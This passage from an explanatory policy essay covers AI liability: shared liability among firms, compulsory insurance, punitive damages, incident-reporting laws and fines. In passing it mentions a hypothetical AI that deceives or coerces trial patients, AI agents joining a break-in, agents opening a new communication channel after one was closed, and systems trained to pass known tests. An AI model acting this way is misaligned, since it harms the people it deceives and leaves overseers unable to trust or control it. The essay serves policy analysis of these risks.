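Each AI firm's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might use its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to set what each bank pays.

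Suppose the earlier firm, worth $500 billion and able to do $10 trillion of harm, had four rivals of the same size. The rule wouldn't directly make the firm more careful, because it still couldn't lose more than $500 billion. But its rivals could now lose $2 trillion between them, which would give them a strong reason to inspect it and share safety tools with it. If this worked perfectly, so that all five took as much care as a single firm worth $2.5 trillion, the chance of catastrophe at each would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%, still four times the right level. Such cooperation might also need an exemption from competition law.

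The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the firm at fault spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. But he notes that a ruined firm might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might sell its technology to someone less careful. The rivals could instead lend the firm the money. He also points out that the public already bears whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay.

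Careful firms have a better reason to object, because the chance that a rival's disaster will bankrupt them leaves them with less future business to protect. Charging riskier firms more would help, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a firm's size, so a firm that doubled its safety spending would owe just as much. The rule also has no effect unless a court first finds somebody liable.

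### When insurers make firms safer

Compulsory insurance would make firms pay for the risk of a catastrophe every year, whether or not one ever happened. Insurers would charge riskier firms more, so a firm could save money by becoming safer. But insurance has its own moral hazard, because an insured firm loses less when something goes wrong. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

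*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects evidence that this happens in some markets but not others. American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Some cyber insurers help their clients hire lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces what the insurer pays without making anyone safer.

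According to Trout, insurers work hardest at preventing losses when they have a few large clients and a lot to lose on each one. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also have more reason to prevent losses when the firm is liable for accidents regardless of fault, because they can then save less money by hiring clever lawyers. A specialized insurer with no competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, since no one can copy the results and undercut it. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record.

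Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few frontier developers to buy insurance. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and could not buy it from its own subsidiaries. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

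Below that level, Trout estimates that insurers would charge 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, so a discount would matter to a developer. But $2 billion is 0.02% of a $10 trillion harm. The insurance would hardly change who pays for such a catastrophe, so most of its value would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

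American nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. Electricity companies mostly refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which nobody would sell them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the government's safety reports.

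The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official 1975 report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found a rate closer to the insurers' estimate. Premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so luck or ordinary caution may explain part of the insurers' accuracy.

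The nuclear insurers' maximum cover has barely grown since 1957, after inflation, so they have never had to bear the cost of a catastrophe. Reactors also change slowly, while AI companies replace their models every year or two. Critics doubt that insurers can price a risk that changes so fast. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover firms that lack basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do, and can charge more for larger operations. The higher premiums would discourage firms from expanding too fast, even if insurers couldn't tell which firms were careful. But Trout found that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

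### Making firms pay for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to sue, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge companies for the risk beforehand. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he also argues that companies should pay for certain AI harms even if nobody can prove they were negligent. At present, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

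Weil also proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a small harm reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. If deploying this system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of what humanity stood to lose in punitive damages.

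At the $13 million that American regulators will spend to prevent one death, eight billion lives are worth about $104 quadrillion, even if we ignore future generations, and a millionth of that is $104 billion. Weil would divide it among the plaintiffs with this formula:

plaintiff's punitive damages = N × (C₁ ÷ C) × (E₁ ÷ E)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, here $104 billion. C₁ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C is the total compensation the company should have expected to owe everybody. If C is $50 million, a patient with $1 million in compensation would get 2% of N, or about $2.1 billion, before the last adjustment.

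That adjustment depends on how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. E₁ is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and close to zero if they hardly affect that risk. E is the average of these values across all the injuries. If E₁ were half of E, the patient would get about $1 billion.

Such a rule might encourage companies to suppress the small warnings without reducing the large risk. For example, a company could train its system never to deceive patients in drug trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. The formula partly guards against this. If the company prevented half of the injuries, N would stay the same and the remaining victims would share the full $104 billion. But a company that prevented or hid all of them would pay no punitive damages.

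Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the formula to give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the larger risk. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he also concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. If only one dangerous system in ten injured anybody first, damages would have to be ten times as large, or about $1 trillion, for companies to expect to pay for the whole risk. A $500 billion company couldn't pay that. Weil's fallback is required insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a company would have to convince an insurer before training or deploying a system.

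American law is also a serious obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the patient in the example would get about 2,000 times the compensation. Juries would also have to choose between experts' estimates of the risk, and an estimate ten times too high would inflate the damages tenfold.

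### Reporting failures before they become public

People can't sue over failures that only the company knows about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, collect reports of accidents and near misses. It identifies seven choices in designing such a system, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count and who learns the reporter's name.

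A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. People report their own mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment, but a regulator who wants to hold companies accountable has to know whom to punish. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes well, and suggest setting up separate ones. Aviation has many, including at least eight voluntary programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration runs for different kinds of worker. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported.

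AI companies now face compulsory reporting in several places, though New York's law has not yet taken effect.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
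| Public access to reports | None, but a yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | None under the public records law | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's deadlines come from the text of the law on CounselStack, and New York's come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives New York's fines and adds that an Illinois law will take effect in 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

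The reporting laws in California and New York could leave out near misses. In the first big test of California's law, a state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, even though about 700 AI agents had taken part. The law covers a short list of incidents, most of which involve death or injury, and it counts a model's deception only if it happens outside an evaluation. New York's law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury.

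OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An obvious first step would be to extend the reporting duty to any unauthorized access to another organization's systems, including during tests.

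Keeping the reports secret protects the companies from scandal, and it probably does more than the fines to encourage reporting. The earlier example of the five AI companies showed that fear of scandal can be enough to keep a company silent, and secrecy removes that fear. If a company has a 20% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine for failing to report adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence.

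When incident reports are kept secret, rivals learn too little from them. California will publish a summary only once a year, combining incidents and leaving out names, while OpenAI's agents took only two days to find a new way to communicate after the company closed the first one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other developers would also need a version that includes technical details but omits the company's name.

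### Fines and permits for harm to strangers

When the victims aren't customers, fines have to do most of the work that reputation does elsewhere. The condition for an adequate incentive, d × (R + F) = H, shows how large they should be:

F = H ÷ d − R

Suppose a failure does $100 million of harm and there is an even chance that people find out and blame the company. If customers don't care, fines and damages should come to $200 million. If customers' leaving would cost the company $200 million, no fine is necessary. A regulator who fined companies in proportion to public anger would tend to impose larger fines when customers leave and smaller ones when they don't care.

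Regulators can also charge companies for creating risk, before anyone gets hurt. If a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane has a 1% chance of killing a road worker, the expected harm is about $130,000, more than 400 times Austin's $300 fine for illegally passing a school bus.

Unlike fines or reputation, permits let a regulator suspend a dangerous activity even if the company can't pay for the damage, so the judgment-proof limit doesn't apply. The company then has to prove it has fixed the problem, whereas a victim who sues usually has to prove the company did something wrong. The regulator can also restrict only the dangerous part of a business, as California did when it closed freeways to Waymo.

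Officials may react to the news as much as customers do. The federal investigation of Waymo and school buses began with a media report about one car, while the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin does not appear in the crash statistics. A regulator can reduce this bias by deciding in advance what to measure, such as how often cars enter closed lanes per million miles, and what rate will lead to a restriction. Everyone can then see whether an order is based on the data or on a video. The measures have to include near misses, because deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet has become more dangerous.

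Regulators could measure chatbots as well, for example by testing how often they give dangerous advice to a simulated user in distress. Companies would train their products to pass any test they knew about, so the testers would have to keep the test conversations secret and change them often. For now, the results could guide fines but not permits, since chatbot makers in the United States don't need a permit.

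### What extra penalties and delays cost

All of these measures have costs, which will sometimes exceed their benefits. Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability is strongest where customers already punish dangerous products. Lawsuits that pay victims $10 million use up more than $10 million in legal expenses. If safety is the only goal, the lawsuits are worth that expense only if they prevent more than $10 million of harm that reputation and regulation would not have prevented.

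That is a good reason to leave ordinary faults to the market when users notice them quickly, as with a chatbot that keeps getting facts wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly concludes that insurance is likely to do little about accidents that hurt only customers. But the argument doesn't extend to catastrophes or harm to pedestrians, because the market pressure it relies on is weak or missing in those cases.

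Delay can also injure people. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles. If a regulator kept the cars off the road and average human drivers drove ten million miles in their place, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. None of the victims would know that a robotaxi could have spared them, so nobody would blame the regulator. Officials therefore have more to fear from allowing a dangerous car than from blocking a safe one, which may make them too cautious.

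The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, but the numbers are much less certain. In the worked example, the right amount of care prevents another $38 billion of expected harm. A delay that achieved this would be worthwhile if the late arrival of medicines, safer products and other benefits cost society less than $38 billion. Waymo could count its crashes over 270 million miles, but nobody has a comparable record for estimating the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe.
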